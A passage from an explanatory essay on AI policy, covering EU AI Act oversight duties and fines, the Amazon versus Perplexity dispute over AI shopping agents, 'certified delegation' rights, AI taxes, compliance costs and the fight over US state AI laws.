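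The EU Act comes closest to regulating autonomy directly. It requires systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, to be designed so that people can oversee, override and stop them. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those whose models pose systemic risks must test the models, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose such risks.

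A fine based on turnover is a much bigger deterrent than the American fines. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $50 billion and could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a required test. The largest EU fine would be 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. If the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught and paying the full amount, it expects to lose $750 million, so breaking the rule isn't profitable. If skipping the test would earn it $2 billion, breaking the rule is profitable even if it is certain to be caught. With a maximum fine of $3 million, the developer would profit in both cases.

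The advantage of such a fine over damages is that the regulator can collect it from a company for breaking the rule, before anyone is hurt and while the company can still pay. But 3% is the maximum, and regulators often settle for less.

None of the American laws in the table lets officials stop a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes giving them that power. He compares powerful models to aircraft and wants qualified outsiders to test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed. He also wants safeguards against favouritism, which is understandable because the government was punishing his company in court.

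### Who may send an agent into a shop

Catastrophe laws don't settle everyday disputes between an agent's user and the owner of a website. The leading American case concerns Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop inside the user's Amazon account. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant an identifying label that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

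Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents may enter websites on a user's behalf.

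The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser then makes the request to Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, which the judges took to mean a person. They held that the shopper was the person gaining access and the assistant was only a tool.

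Developers can therefore reduce their legal risk by running agents on the user's device, even though the shop receives similar traffic either way. The ruling also moves responsibility from the company that built the agent to the person who uses it. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals, which was a good reason to reject it. But users have no control over how often the agent loads a page or how well it resists prompt injection.

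Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. Ropes & Gray cite LinkedIn, which failed to stop the data company hiQ under the hacking law but later won $500,000 and a permanent ban after a court found that hiQ had broken its user agreement. The judges in Amazon's case also stressed that they weren't creating a legal regime for AI agents, and that a different design might lead to a different result.

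The companies also disagree about Amazon's motive. Amazon says the assistant creates security risks. Perplexity replied that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, and that Amazon was trying to keep its customers from using a rival's product. Both could be true, because an agent inside a customer's account is a target for attackers, and Amazon earns money from sponsored products that an agent would ignore. The appeals court found that a ban would "impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

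The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed a new complaint, claiming that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted a statement the company had made to the court. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December the trial judge narrowed the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

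### Delegation rights

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who ought to decide such cases, regardless of the hacking laws. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let software do what she can already do by hand in her account. She can withdraw it at any time, and the agent gains no powers that she lacks. Their economic model consists of a user, an agent provider and a platform such as Amazon.

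A platform that can refuse any agent can protect its systems, but it can also wait until others have invested and then demand a share. Suppose an agent provider and its users spend $60 million adapting an agent to one shop, and the result is worth $100 million to them. Once they have spent the money, the shop can threaten to block the agent unless it gets half of that value. They would then have spent $60 million to get $50 million, so if they foresee the threat, they won't adapt the agent.

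Letting users send any agent they like removes the threat but leaves some of the danger with other people. If $10 million of security work would prevent $30 million of expected harm, but only $5 million of that harm would fall on the agent provider, the provider won't do the work. The platform and its other customers would bear the other $25 million, like the fishery downstream of the mill.

Zhang and Xu favour a compromise they call *certified delegation*. An agent gains protected access if it meets set standards, such as clear permission from the user, records that others can check, and limits on how fast it makes requests. The platform can't turn away a qualifying agent just because it is a machine, but can still block others. This gives the provider a reason to pay for the $10 million of security work, because without it the agent loses its protected access.

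The proposal fits the Comet dispute well. A certified assistant could hardly refuse to identify itself, and Amazon would need a better reason than lost advertising to exclude it. The difficulty is choosing the certifier and keeping the standard up to date. Amazon would benefit from a standard that few agents could meet, and Perplexity from one that nearly all could. Certification does better than either extreme in Zhang and Xu's simulations, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and don't claim to have measured any real dispute. They also accept that platforms should keep more control where other people's private messages are involved.

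### Taxing AI

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons for a tax: to make companies pay for harm they cause, to share out gains and losses that fall on different people, and to fund the regulators. Governments already know how to collect taxes and companies know how to pay them, so a tax could start sooner than a new inspection system. In the United States, a tax bill can also pass the Senate by a simple majority under a special budget procedure, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes.

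Data centres' demand for electricity has contributed to higher bills for people living nearby. Taxes work best on something officials can measure, and power companies measure how much electricity each customer uses. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax directly on data centres' electricity use. Ohio instead has a tariff that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, so that households don't pay for power lines built for demand that never comes.

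Nobody has a way to measure the danger of an agent's access. A tax on electricity or computing power would cost a developer the same whether its agents ran in a sandbox or held the passwords to a thousand companies. It might also make safety work more expensive, because automated monitors need computing power too. A similar problem appeared in Pinter's model, where a charge on the wrong sector made people worse off. A government could instead charge companies for each reported incident, but that would give them a reason to report fewer.

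Other proposals aim to share wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public investment fund. Amodei suggests that taxes on AI companies could help pay for a basic income if many people permanently lose their jobs. Such taxes might be fair, but they would do little to change what developers connect to the internet.

Faivre and Cen acknowledge that companies can pass a tax on to customers, move their computers abroad or lobby for exemptions. They also doubt that taxes suit harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which people have a right not to suffer at all. They see taxes as a complement to other rules. The most useful tax for controlling access may be one that funds inspectors, who, unlike tax collectors, can examine an AI system's permissions.

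### What the rules could cost

The criticism that safety rules protect large developers from start-ups also applies to these laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said at a debate on 1 December that differing state laws burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

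This argument has force against strict liability and compulsory insurance, which could apply to companies of any size. The $150 million premium in the earlier example would be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, but more than most start-ups will ever earn. The argument is weaker against the Illinois audit requirement, which applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

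Delay also costs users. If a new agent is worth $100 million a month to its users beyond what they pay, a three-month safety review costs them $300 million. If a failure would do $50 billion of harm, the review is worth that delay only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 0.6 percentage points. Some reviews would easily do that, but others would add paperwork without making the agent safer. Amodei himself argues that regulators often lack the information to judge such trade-offs, and that rules written in 2023 might have missed the real dangers.

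The industry's own estimate of the cost is much less rigorous. The CCIA's chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate doesn't subtract the harm that the state laws might prevent.

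### Enforcement and the fight over state law

Officials in the US and Europe can now demand answers from AI developers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an FTC official confirmed in Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a developer that breaks a published safety promise may face action even without an AI-specific law.

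Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and order changes. A developer that ignores a formal demand or gives misleading answers can face the same 3% fine as one that breaks the main rules, so withholding information could be expensive for a company with OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. The power to demand information would have been useful in the summer, when the public had to wait weeks for details that only OpenAI had.

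States have passed most of the US rules, and the Trump administration has tried to stop them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with laws the administration considers onerous. In July the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state laws where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC answers that only Congress, not the president or an agency, can abolish a state's law.

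Federal pressure can block state AI regulation without a court ruling. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a state bill on frontier AI was "unfixable". The bill had passed a state House committee without opposition but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Republican who wrote the bill, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator.

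Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year ban instead (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI," and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the ban.

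The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of the Illinois law. Whether the bill would cancel that law or only prevent others like it depends on what "new" means. In November Trahan, a Democrat, proposed turning the clause into a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also require audits of AI systems that help build new AI. Obernolte, a Republican, hadn't agreed to her version.

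The case for overriding state law depends partly on how much the laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially harmonised and says they are already a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. A developer that wrote its framework to satisfy Illinois would probably meet most of what the other two states require, so the argument that differing state laws cause confusion is weaker for frontier safety than for subjects such as children's online privacy.

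Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto, and President Trump has promised never to stifle AI. A tax could avoid the filibuster, but Trump could still veto it. For now, stricter American rules depend mainly on the states, and the first Illinois audits don't start until 2028.
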